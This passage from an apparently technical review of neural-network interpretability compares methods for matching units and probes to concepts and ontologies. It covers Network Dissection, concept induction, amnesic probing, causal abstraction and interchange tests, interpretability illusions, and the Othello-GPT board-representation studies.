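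Later methods, four of which Lee and colleagues describe, have mostly replaced the original Network Dissection for naming units. Fong and colleagues matched concepts to weighted combinations of units, which represented the concepts better than single units did. Mu and colleagues matched units to logical combinations of concepts, such as "(water or river) and not blue", which raised the overlap scores. MILAN generates descriptions of units in ordinary language. CLIP-Dissect doesn't need pixel labels. It compares a unit's most activating images with 20,000 common English words using CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same vector space. These methods expand the list of concepts or make it less rigid, but in most cases a person or another trained model still supplies the words.

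### Bringing in the hierarchy

Network Dissection and TCAV treat concepts as unrelated items, so they provide little evidence about an ontology. In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu linked Broden's 672 object labels to WordNet and used its "is a kind of" relation to create labels for more general concepts. For example, the region for "animal" in a photograph is the union of the regions for its dogs, cats and other animals. This increased the number of concepts to 1,177 without any new labelling. In AlexNet, more than half of the concepts that matched a unit by overlap were derived in this way.

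This shows that many units match a general term that the original list lacked. It cannot show that the network contains WordNet's hierarchy, because the labels already include that hierarchy. Every pixel labelled "cat" also counts as "animal", regardless of how the network represents cats.

Pascal Hitzler's research group uses a hierarchy differently, in a method called concept induction. For each neuron, they take images that activate it strongly as positive examples and images that activate it weakly as negative examples. A knowledge base lists what each image contains, and a large class hierarchy supplies more general terms for these contents. DL-Learner or a similar program then searches for a class expression that separates the two sets, as in the train experiments but with a far larger vocabulary.

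The group's first experiments, in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, explained classifications and not yet neurons, but they already showed that many different expressions can fit the same images. They used SUMO, a general ontology of about 25,000 terms, as background knowledge. Given three photographs of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones, DL-Learner returned ten expressions that fit all six, among them "contains a window", "contains a roadway" and "contains no ceiling". In another run, it described mountain scenes as containing a body of water because every mountain photograph happened to include a river or a lake. SUMO's categories also affected the results. SUMO doesn't class shelves as furniture, so "contains no furniture" failed to separate warehouses from workrooms.

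An expression that fits the examples is therefore only a hypothesis. In later work on neurons, the group tested such hypotheses by retrieving new images of the proposed concept and checking whether the neuron responded to them. Without this test, the method could not tell a neuron that responds to mountains from one that responds to lakes when its examples always contain both.

### A test at three depths

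The early studies of neurons used object labels and looked only at the last dense layer of a network. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, who had worked with Hitzler on those studies, changed both the labels and the layers in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026). They examined middle, middle-to-deep and deep layers in four convolutional designs, using five sets of agricultural photographs. The inputs were patches of 20 by 20 pixels from five fixed places in each photograph, and most of them showed background. The knowledge base described each patch by measurements, such as edge strength or texture coarseness, sorted into intervals.

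DL-Learner induced each expression from 70% of the patches. Dalal and colleagues then split the other 30% into patches that satisfied the expression and patches that did not, and compared the neuron's activations on the two groups. They accepted an expression if the activations were significantly higher on the first group (p < 0.05) and the difference was at least of medium size. Each case paired a neuron with one family of measurements, such as edges. Of 105,000 pairs, 48,013 were tested and 13,164 passed, which is 27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of all pairs. By chance alone, at most about 5% of the tested pairs would pass, so many of the associations must be real. One neuron can pass with several families, so these percentages are not shares of neurons. The sample was also favourable, because Dalal and colleagues had selected neurons whose activations varied a lot and correlated with the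 network's confidence.

The average success rate fell with depth, from 40.2% in the middle layers to 26.9% and then 12.0% in the deepest. The study's design could explain part of this drop. A language model had recommended which measurements to try at each depth, and the two most successful families, edges and Gabor filters (which respond to stripes at a given scale and angle), were tried only in the middle layers. But the design can't explain all of it, because Dalal and colleagues tested Tamura features, which measure visible texture, at all three depths, and the success rate for these features also fell, from 55.2% to 46.6% to 33.6%.

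In Network Dissection, the labels got better towards the end of the network, but here they got worse. These results are compatible because the two studies used different vocabularies. Objects are a good vocabulary for late layers and a poor one for early layers, while the reverse is true of edges and textures. We therefore can't conclude from either trend that one layer is more interpretable than another in general. For the same reason, an ontology of boats would probably describe the early layers of the harbour network poorly, even if the network recognised every boat.

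The labels also did not match how the networks behaved. In the earlier patch experiments, the networks trained on cassava leaves classified photographs well from the background alone. Yet cassava had the lowest success rate, 19.2%, while sugarcane, where the networks depended less on background, had the highest, 40.5%. Dalal and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different things, and that their associations do not establish what influences a classification.

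### WordNet in the vocabulary of language models

Language models offer a more direct test of relations, because they store words as vectors that we can compare geometrically. In its last step, a language model compares its activations with a stored vector for each item in its vocabulary, and the items whose vectors fit best become the most probable next words. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2024) derives what the relation "is a kind of" should look like among these vectors.

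Suppose the vector v(animal) pushes the model towards naming an animal, and v(mammal) towards naming a mammal. Going from the first to the second should make mammals more likely relative to other animals. It shouldn't change how likely the model is to name an animal at all, because mammals are animals already. In suitably scaled coordinates, the difference between the two vectors should then be perpendicular to the vector for the more general concept:

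v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0

For instance, if v(animal) is (1, 0) and v(mammal) is (1, 1), the difference is (0, 1), and its dot product with v(animal) is zero. Angles depend on how the coordinates are scaled, so Park and colleagues first rescaled the space using the spread of the vocabulary's vectors. They then estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 model families, using the words that belong under each concept. The angles they measured were close to the predicted 90 degrees. As expected, words they had left out of the estimates also had much larger projections onto their concept's vector than random words did.

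The perpendicular angles are weaker evidence than they seem, because nested word lists can produce them even when the vectors have nothing to do with meaning. Suppose ten animal words have vectors of length 1, each perpendicular to the other nine. If v(animal) is the average of all ten and v(mammal) is the average of four of them, then v(animal) · v(animal) is 10 × (1/10)² = 1/10, and v(animal) · v(mammal) is 4 × (1/10) × (1/4) = 1/10. Since the two products are equal, v(animal) is exactly perpendicular to v(mammal) − v(animal), as predicted, only because the list of mammals is part of the list of animals. Park and colleagues' estimate is more elaborate than an average, so this doesn't prove that their angles are an artefact, but one should compare them with the angles for nested lists of random words.

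The words left out of the estimates are better evidence, because a vector fitted to a random list of words would not pick out further members of the list. They indicate that many WordNet categories correspond to directions in these models' vocabularies. The vocabulary vectors can't show whether a model uses the hierarchy when it works out an answer.

### What a probe's accuracy leaves out

Hewitt and Liang's control with random labels, described earlier, shows how much a probe's score may reflect the probe itself. In their part-of-speech experiments, the real task was to predict from a word's activations whether it was a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "harbour" might always have tag 17. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on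 the control task.

Suppose that a linear probe gets 95% of the real tags and 60% of the random ones right, and a probe with a hidden layer gets 96% and 90%. The second probe is slightly more accurate on the real tags, but its selectivity is 6 points, compared with 35 for the first, so its high score is much weaker evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang found this kind of pattern in ELMo, an early language model, where the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate on the real task.

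The control works because words recur. When every photograph in a set shows something different, a probe that has memorised random labels for its training images gains nothing on new ones, so testing on new photographs already guards against plain memorisation. But if the same things keep appearing, that test isn't enough. If the harbour office has a thousand photographs of only twenty boats, a probe could learn to recognise each boat individually and appear to have found FishingBoat. One could test for this by assigning each boat a random label, or by keeping some boats out of the training set.

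A selective probe can still find concepts that don help the network with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The tense of the verb and the number of its subject or object didn't help with this task, but probes could still decode them, largely because the word vectors the models started with already contained this information from earlier training, and the new training didn't remove it. In artificial tasks, models even encoded properties that varied independently of the right answer, and probes recovered these well above chance.

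This seems to conflict with the train experiments, in which mapping networks could not find the irrelevant concept of an open-roofed car. But the probed networks had learned only to sort trains, and the probes read their last layers. A modern language or vision model usually begins with pretraining on many kinds of data. A concept decodable from such a model may reflect that pretraining rather than the current task. The relevance hypothesis of de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite is therefore much weaker for these models, since irrelevant concepts will often be decodable too.

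### Changing the labelled images

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested whether these methods explain a network the same way when only the labelled images change. The network classified photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The two sets of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal, are both parts of Broden.

Ramaswamy and colleagues first used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. For 60 of the neurons, the two labels were very different. Neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and neuron 384 changed from "washer" to "bicycle". A neuron's score for the label from the other dataset was usually below the threshold of 0.04, which suggests that most of these neurons don't respond to both things.

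Concept activation vectors were no more stable. For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both datasets, the vectors trained on one dataset had an average cosine similarity of 0.078 with those trained on the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Even for "ceiling", one of the more stable concepts, the similarity was only 0.267. Yet the classifiers that produced the vectors worked well on their own datasets.

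Two nearly perpendicular vectors can both detect a concept if several of the network's activations correlate with it. Suppose one activation rises with the shape of a dog and another with the lawn it stands on. In photographs where dogs always stand on lawns, either activation alone will identify them. Which one a classifier relies on depends on what else is in the pictures, and the two datasets differ greatly in their content. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences explain the results. They recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training images, which should reduce the problem but doesn't show which of the correlated activations the network uses.

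Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts in an explanation are often harder to learn than the class they explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom". A network that recognises bathrooms more easily than bathtubs is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first recognising bathtubs. This is a serious objection to reading an axiom such as "a room with a bathtub is a bathroom" as a step in the computation. The comparison is slightly uneven, because they used a linear classifier on another network's features to measure how learnable the concepts were, while the figures for the classes came from a network trained directly on those classes. Some concepts may therefore have seemed harder than they were for the scene network.

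### Matched and unmatched units

A match that passes all of these checks shows that certain activations reliably occur with a concept on inputs like the labelled ones, but it provides little evidence about other inputs. Freiesleben cites a suggestion by Boge (2023) that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which play the role of a concept in some contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. A unit that responds to the lawn would be such a proxy for "dog". Because an ontology consists mostly of relations, a network full of proxies could match its vocabulary well but still fit its axioms poorly.

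Units without a match are harder to interpret. In the AlexNet layer described above, 62 of the 256 units had no description that raters accepted. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit for a human concept will score badly if Broden has no label for that concept. A unit might also respond to several unrelated things, as Massidda and Bacciu say most units do in practice, or contribute to a concept that is spread over many units. Or it might respond to a regularity that people have no word for. A low overlap score doesn't distinguish these cases. Longer logical combinations will raise the score, but a description like "cat or car or striped" can be accurate without explaining what, if anything, the three have in common for the network.

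A unit can also get the wrong label when the right concept is missing from the list. If the list for the harbour photographs contains "boat" but not "crane", a unit that responds to the orange crane may overlap with the boats in front of it by more than 4%. The method will then label the unit a boat detector, and readers can't tell from the score that "crane" was missing.

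## Changing an encoded concept and watching the output

Between 2016 and 2019, studies with probes found many kinds of information in networks' activations, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Interventions test which kinds affect what a network does. An intervention edits one piece of encoded information and leaves the input and the rest of the layer unchanged, so any difference in the output must come from the edit.

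### Removing a property from BERT

If a network uses a property for a task, removing the property should make the network worse at it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words. It studied six properties of a word: its grammatical relation to the word it depends on, its coarse part of speech, its fine-grained part of speech, the type of named entity it belongs to, whether it starts a phrase, and whether it ends one.

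A linear probe predicts a property from an activation vector h by computing Wh, where W is a matrix of learned weights. Elazar and colleagues multiplied h by a projection matrix P for which WP = 0, so the probe's output is always zero. For example, if a probe uses only the first of two activations, the projection turns (3, 5) into (0, 5). A new probe may still be able to predict the property from the remaining activations, so they repeated the training and projection until the latest probe was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

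Removing a large part of a vector can do damage whatever that part contains, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. In the first experiment, BERT could see the words it had to predict, and its accuracy before any edit was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
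|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase start | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase end | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a property that can be decoded but isn't used. The probe identified them far better than chance, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction. This result applies only to the last step of the model, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered prediction accuracy by between 0.8 and 1.5 points.

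The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, even though the effect was large. The procedure removed 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, and removing random directions did almost as much harm. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained the last step. This restored accuracy fully for the coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the edit for grammatical relations had also removed other information.

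They found almost no rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the importance of its property (p = 0.87), and concluded that probing results do not indicate importance. That conclusion depends on how the probes are scored. An accuracy of 93.5% for named entities is only 7 points better than guessing, while 76.0% for grammatical relations is 65 points better. Subtracting the guessing rate from each probe's accuracy in the table gives a rank correlation of about 0.77 with the loss in word prediction. Six properties are too few to establish whether probe accuracy tracks importance, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a probe can detect a property well without the model using it.

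*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a similar test that removed attention heads from GPT-2. These are the components that move information between words. Removing the heads essential for named entities raised the model's prediction loss by 4.22, more than for any other property. Here too, the probing results did not reflect how important a property was. Removing heads can also remove unrelated information, so researchers have since looked for more precise edits. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two projection methods that should remove less unrelated information.

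### Swapping a concept between two inputs

Removal can show that a network needs a concept, but an ontology also implies what should happen when the concept takes a different value. Causal abstraction turns this into a criterion. Beckers and Halpern (2019) defined it for causal models in general, and Geiger and colleagues (2024) extended it to concepts spread over many neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) give the definitions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, and in practice the test has five steps:

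1. Write the hypothesis as a high-level model, a graph without loops in which each variable's value follows from the values of its parents.
2. Choose an alignment map φ, which turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates and is reversible. Assign a separate block of coordinates to each variable. Some coordinates may remain unassigned.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Run the network on the source and record the block for one variable. Then run it on the base, overwrite that block with the recorded values, reverse φ and let the network finish.
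4. Make the same swap in the high-level model: compute its output for the base, but give the variable the value it has for the source.
5. Compare the two outputs. The share of pairs on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If the high-level model is a true abstraction of the network, its outputs match the network's for every such swap. The train ontology gives a two-step rule. First, an intermediate variable M ("long freight train") is true if the train is both long and a freight train. Second, the train is of type B if M is true or it is a passenger train.

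Two invented networks both classify every train correctly. In network 1, the activation a₁ is 1 for long freight trains, a₂ is 1 for passenger trains, and the output is "type B" if either is 1. In network 2, a₁ is 1 for *every* type B train, and the output depends on a₁ alone. For both networks, the hypothesis is that a₁ represents M. In this example, the short freight train has two short freight wagons, the long freight train has two long ones, and the passenger train has a single long passenger car.

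| Base | Source | M in the source | Rule's output | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short freight | Long freight | True | Type B | Type B | Type B |
| Long freight | Short freight | False | Not type B | Not type B | Not type B |
| Short freight | Passenger | False | Not type B | Not type B | **Type B** |
| Passenger | Short freight | False | Type B | Type B | **Not type B** |

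Network 1 has an accuracy of 100% on these four pairs and network 2 has 50%. Both networks give the expected output on the first two swaps, which are the ones most people would think of. They differ on the last two, where the trains differ in type but have the same value of M, so swapping M should change nothing. The swap changes the output of network 2 because a₁ encodes the type of the train rather than the intermediate concept. If passenger trains were rare in the data, a probe for long freight trains on a₁ would look accurate in both networks.

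The ontology alone doesn't determine the graph in step 1. Someone could just as well write the rule in terms of wagons, with different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that many algorithms can align with the same network, so passing the test with one ontology doesn't rule out another.

### Switching train concepts on and off

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2023), in *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception*, ran a related test on their type A network. They set a concept to "present" or "absent" instead of copying activations from a source image, and used the ontology to work out what the network should answer. For example, a train with a passenger car but no reinforced car is not a war train. If the edit adds a reinforced car to the activations without changing the image, the network should answer "type A".

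They first looked for neurons whose activations separate images with the concept from images without it. Their preferred measure is 1 minus the overlap of the two activation distributions, so a neuron scores 1 if the distributions never overlap and 0 if they are identical. They then switched the concept on by setting each selected neuron to its median activation over images with the concept, and off by using the median over images without it.

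Of about two million neurons, between 9 and 22 passed a strict threshold for each of four relevant concepts, depending on the concept and the measure. None passed for four irrelevant concepts. Edits that should have changed the network's answer did so in 96.2% to 100% of images. Edits that should have made no difference left the answer unchanged in 98.5% to 99.5% of images. The exception was switching off "has a passenger car" in type A trains that should have stayed type A, which left the answer unchanged in only 74.5%.

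One of these results corresponds to the swaps that network 2 fails. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite switched off "war train" in trains that are type A because they are empty, and the network still classified 98.7% of them as type A. If the selected neurons had encoded only the type, switching them off would have changed the answer. The network therefore seems to have separable variables for the two ways of being type A. Its accuracy and the mapping networks could not establish this.

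They also tried an existing method that edits activations until a probe changes its answer. It gave the expected output for only 65% to 87% of images, compared with 93% to 99.6% for the medians. They attribute the lower rate to redundancy, because a probe can learn a concept from a few of the neurons that carry it, and an edit aimed at the probe then leaves the others unchanged. So an edit that changes a probe's answer but not the network's output is poor evidence that the network doesn't use the concept.

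The high figures also have a weakness, because the ontology's predictions helped select the neurons later used to confirm those predictions. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite chose how many neurons to edit by trying different numbers on validation images and keeping the one that best produced the expected outputs. They tuned only one threshold, which leaves little room for overfitting, and they tested on different images. It would still be useful to know how well the same tuning works for a false ontology, such as one in which a war train needs an open roof.

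A 2025 revision, *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, used fewer labelled images and averaged its results over five runs. Switching off the passenger car when this should make no difference was no longer an exception, and worked in 99.0% of cases. The lowest figures came from edits that *should* change the answer: 91.0% for switching off the passenger car, 92.0% for switching off the reinforced car and 92.8% for switching on the passenger car. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute the two low passenger-car figures to the relation between passenger cars and empty trains.

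They tested that relation by editing one concept and using a mapping network to detect the other. After they switched on "empty train" for 1,000 images of trains with passenger cars, the mapping network for passenger cars changed its answer to "absent" in 95.6% of them. After they switched on "passenger car" for 1,000 images of empty trains, the mapping network for empty trains changed its answer in only 2%. The ontology implies both changes, because if no empty train has a passenger car, then no train with a passenger car is empty. But in the network, "empty train" seems to influence "passenger car" and not the reverse.

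This is direct but mixed evidence about structural match. Even the 95.6% needs some caution, because the mapping network for passenger cars may depend on some of the neurons that the edit overwrote. In that case, the mapping network's answer would change even if the edited network had inferred nothing.

The method also worked on photographs of traffic signs, where edits for "black symbol" and "black band" gave the expected output in 91.4% to 100% of cases. A test on ImageNet is harder to interpret. A network recognised 70% of Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, but only 36% after de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite covered the dogs' faces. Switching on the concept "Rhodesian ridgeback face" raised this to 64%. However, all the examples of the concept were ridgebacks, so the edited neurons may represent the breed rather than its face, just as a₁ represents the type in network 2.

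### Unit tests for concepts

In programming, a unit test checks one required behaviour of a component. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) wrote four such tests in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions that concepts must meet. They tested five image networks, three of them pretrained, using images of simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. For example, a "dax" was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines.

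The networks largely passed the first three tests:

- **Grounding.** Changing only the shape in an image should change the predicted class accordingly. Accuracy was about 98%. When 99% of the training images in each class had the same colour, the pretrained networks still reached 75% on images that broke this link, compared with 5.6% for guessing.
- **Types.** A probe that has learned "vertical" from ovals should recognise vertical rectangles. Accuracy was around 75% after training on one class per concept, and higher after training on many.
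- **Modularity.** Removing the layout from the activations should leave the shape and the outline decodable, and it mostly did.

The fourth test was causal. Once the layout concept was removed, a network should no longer distinguish classes that differ only in layout. All five networks failed this test, because their accuracy on the removed concept stayed far above chance. Removing more directions did not help, because it lowered accuracy on the other concepts as well.

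Lovering and Pavlick offer two explanations. The networks may represent "dax" separately from the concepts that define it, and the prediction may rely on "dax" directly. Alternatively, the method may not have fully removed those concepts. Lovering and Pavlick used the same projection method as Elazar and colleagues but reported results for a single round, which removes only the most prominent direction. If a network encodes a concept redundantly, as the train network does, copies of it will remain after one round. The predictor was also a linear classifier that Lovering and Pavlick trained on each network's final activations, so for the pretrained networks the test is better evidence about that classifier than about any computation the network already performed.

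They looked for the missing causal link in earlier layers, but the results were inconclusive. In most networks, the simple concepts became decodable before the classes that combine them, and the overall error rates were close to those expected if the classes depended on the concepts. But on individual images, the concept probes and class probes made different mistakes until the last layer. If a network classified a dax by first recognising ovals, it should have misclassified the images in which it mistook ovals for rectangles.

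### An edit that works through a dormant path

An edit can produce exactly the expected output and still have found the wrong part of the network. Makelov and colleagues (2024) described how this happens when researchers search for a direction in a layer along which swaps have the desired effect. Suppose the harbour network has three activations:

- h₁ is 1 for fishing boats and 0 otherwise, but nothing later depends on it.
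- h₂ is 0 for every photograph, although later layers would respond to it.
- h₃ is also 1 for fishing boats and 0 otherwise, and the output normally depends on it.

Suppose the output is 2h₂ + h₃, and the activations are (1, 0, 1) for a fishing boat and (0, 0, 0) for a ferry. With the ferry as the base and the fishing boat as the source, we replace the ferry's sum h₁ + h₂ with the fishing boat's and keep the ferry's difference h₁ − h₂ and its h₃. The sum changes from 0 to 1, so the ferry's activations become (½, ½, 0). The output is then 2 × ½ + 0 = 1, the same as for a fishing boat.

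The swap passes the interchange test perfectly, but it leaves h₃, which carries the concept in normal operation, unchanged. The edit takes the information from h₁, an activation the network doesn't use, and passes it on through h₂, which no photograph ever activates. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Wu and colleagues (2024) defended the search for such directions, arguing that this definition rejects too much because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. They also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice resulted from how that team had trained and evaluated its edits. These arguments are a reason not to discard every direction that has an unused component. But the example would still mislead anyone who wants to know how the network normally recognises fishing boats.

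The disagreement is partly about which interventions should count as evidence, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) ties this question to whether the map should be linear. Two further checks would expose the problem in the harbour example. Swapping h₁ or h₂ on its own has no effect, and h₂ never takes the value ½ with real photographs. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's edits do better on the second check because they set each neuron to a median of its activations on real images, although the combination of values may still be one that no image produces.

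### Maps that are too flexible

The definition of causal abstraction allows the alignment map φ to be nonlinear. Sutter and colleagues prove that without a linearity restriction, any network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They assume, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations in a layer and that every possible output can be produced by some activations of that layer.

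Network 2 illustrates why. Suppose it also has an activation a₂ that is a different number for each drawing, in no meaningful order, and has no effect on the output. A sufficiently flexible map can use a₂ to identify the drawing, then encode in separate coordinates whether it shows a long freight train and whether it shows a passenger train. After a swap, the reverse map produces activations with a₁ = 1 if the rule gives "type B" and a₁ = 0 otherwise. All four swaps in the table then succeed because the map computes the rule, even though the network still has no variable for M that affects its output.

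Sutter and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They tested Pythia language models on a task in which the model has to name the person who receives something in a sentence. With flexible maps, even untrained models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy. The smallest trained models, which cannot do the task, also aligned with the algorithm for it. When the researchers repeated earlier experiments on small networks, differences between layers that linear maps had revealed disappeared with flexible maps.

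This matters for mapping networks because de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite considered linear probes too weak for the concepts in ontologies. The theorem does not apply directly to a mapping network, which is far from arbitrarily flexible and learns from concept labels rather than the results of swaps. But a mapping network is also not reversible, because many different activations make it output "fishing boat". It therefore doesn't determine which edit would add a fishing boat, and a search for one may find activations that affect only the mapping network. If researchers replace the mapping network with a large reversible map and train that map until the swaps succeed, the theorem does apply.

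Several restrictions can make the test informative again, and the usual one is to allow only linear maps, which rules out the lookup table. Whether this is justified depends on how networks store concepts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, but cites small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that clearly do. A study of a network trained on the board game Othello also reported a non-linear representation, though others have disputed it. So if a linear test fails, as Lovering and Pavlick's did, the network may not use the concept, or may store it in a form that a linear map cannot capture.

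A non-linear map can still provide evidence if researchers fit it to concept labels alone and freeze it before trying the swaps, preferably on combinations of concepts absent from the fitting data. They should also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, and to the trained network using a false rule. If either control scores as well as the trained network does with the proposed rule, the accuracy comes from the map rather than from what the network learned.

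Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy. But as the Pythia models progressed through training, simpler maps became enough to reach perfect accuracy. This suggests comparing the simplest map that achieves alignment in a trained model with the simplest that does so in an untrained copy, which requires no fixed limit on complexity. The comparison may be better evidence of what the model has learned than the accuracy of the best map.

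## Networks whose computation has been worked out

Researchers have reconstructed part of the computation in a few networks, so we can compare it with the description a person would have written. One of these is the Othello network, where the dispute over its non-linear representation was largely about vocabulary.

### Othello and the choice of variables

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. Each game was only a list of moves such as "C5, C6", and the task was to predict the next move. The model never received the rules or a picture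 of the board, yet its most probable move was illegal in only 0.01% of test positions. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of the game tree, from the training data.

Most people would describe an Othello board by listing which squares are black, white or empty. Li and colleagues trained probes for these three concepts. Linear probes classified 79.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with 73.3% in an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reached 98.3%, compared with 74.6% in an untrained network. They concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially non-linear way.

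They also showed that the model uses this representation. They adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe reported a different colour for one square, and then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones. Without the edit, they would have averaged 2.68. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach.

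Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network for different concepts. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Their best results in any layer were:

| Probe | Concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
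| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |
| None (commonest state of each square at that point in the game) | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |

The first two moves of a game show how the two descriptions are related. The game begins with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which turns D5 black. White replies with C6, which turns D5 white again.

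| Square | Colour after C5 | For white, who moves next | Colour after C6 | For black, who moves next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | Black | Yours | Black | Mine |
| C6 | Empty | Empty | White | Yours |
| D4 | Black | Yours | Black | Mine |
| D5 | Black | Yours | White | Yours |
| E4 | White | Mine | White | Yours |
| E5 | Black | Yours | Black | Mine |

D4 stays black but changes from "yours" to "mine", while D5 changes colour but remains "yours". Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then m = c × t and c = m × t, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate either description into the other without loss.

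However, the translation requires multiplication, and a linear probe can only compute weighted sums, so it can't combine m and t into c even if the activations encode both along straight directions. This would explain the 75% in the table. In a later re-test, always answering "empty", the most common state in these games, was right for 46% of squares. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would score about 46 + 54/2 = 73%. A non-linear probe can do the multiplication itself, so its high score partly reflects the probe's own computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about the original study.

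Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" suits the task better than labelling them by colour, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players: the new disc must trap some of "yours" between itself and one of "mine". With colour labels, the rule has to be stated separately for black and white. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

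The new vocabulary also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations. In the position after C5, white can legally play C4, C6 or E6. If D5 belonged to white, the legal moves would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5, so a successful edit of D5 has to remove C6 and add B5, D3 and F5. Over 1,000 test cases, this method left an average of 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the more elaborate method of Li and colleagues.

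*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-tested the probes by comparing them with classifiers that did not compute any colour changes. These classifiers were trained on simple summaries of the moves, such as who last placed a disc on a square and how long ago. For black and white, they reached 80% and the linear probe reached 74%, so the probe provided no evidence that the network tracks colour changes. For "mine" and "theirs", the classifiers reached 81% and the linear probe reached 98.6%, recovering about 92% of what the classifiers had missed.

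An ontology of Othello could easily define the better concept:

Mine ≡ (Black ⊓ BlackToMove) ⊔ (White ⊓ WhiteToMove).

So the network's concept was expressible, but an ontology's author would probably not have chosen it as a basic one. Someone who tested only linear probes for colour might have concluded that the network does not represent the board. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Separate probes can also miss how concepts are related. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts in Othello, but a collection of linear probes treats "D5 is mine" and "D6 is mine" as unrelated.

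### What the board leaves unexplained

Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the model's predicted moves were often all legal in a layer where the probes still misread part of the board. If the model always worked out the board before applying the rules, the board should be correct in an earlier layer than the moves. Late in the game, few squares are empty and many of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet edits to the model's internal board still changed the moves in late positions, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. The model seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

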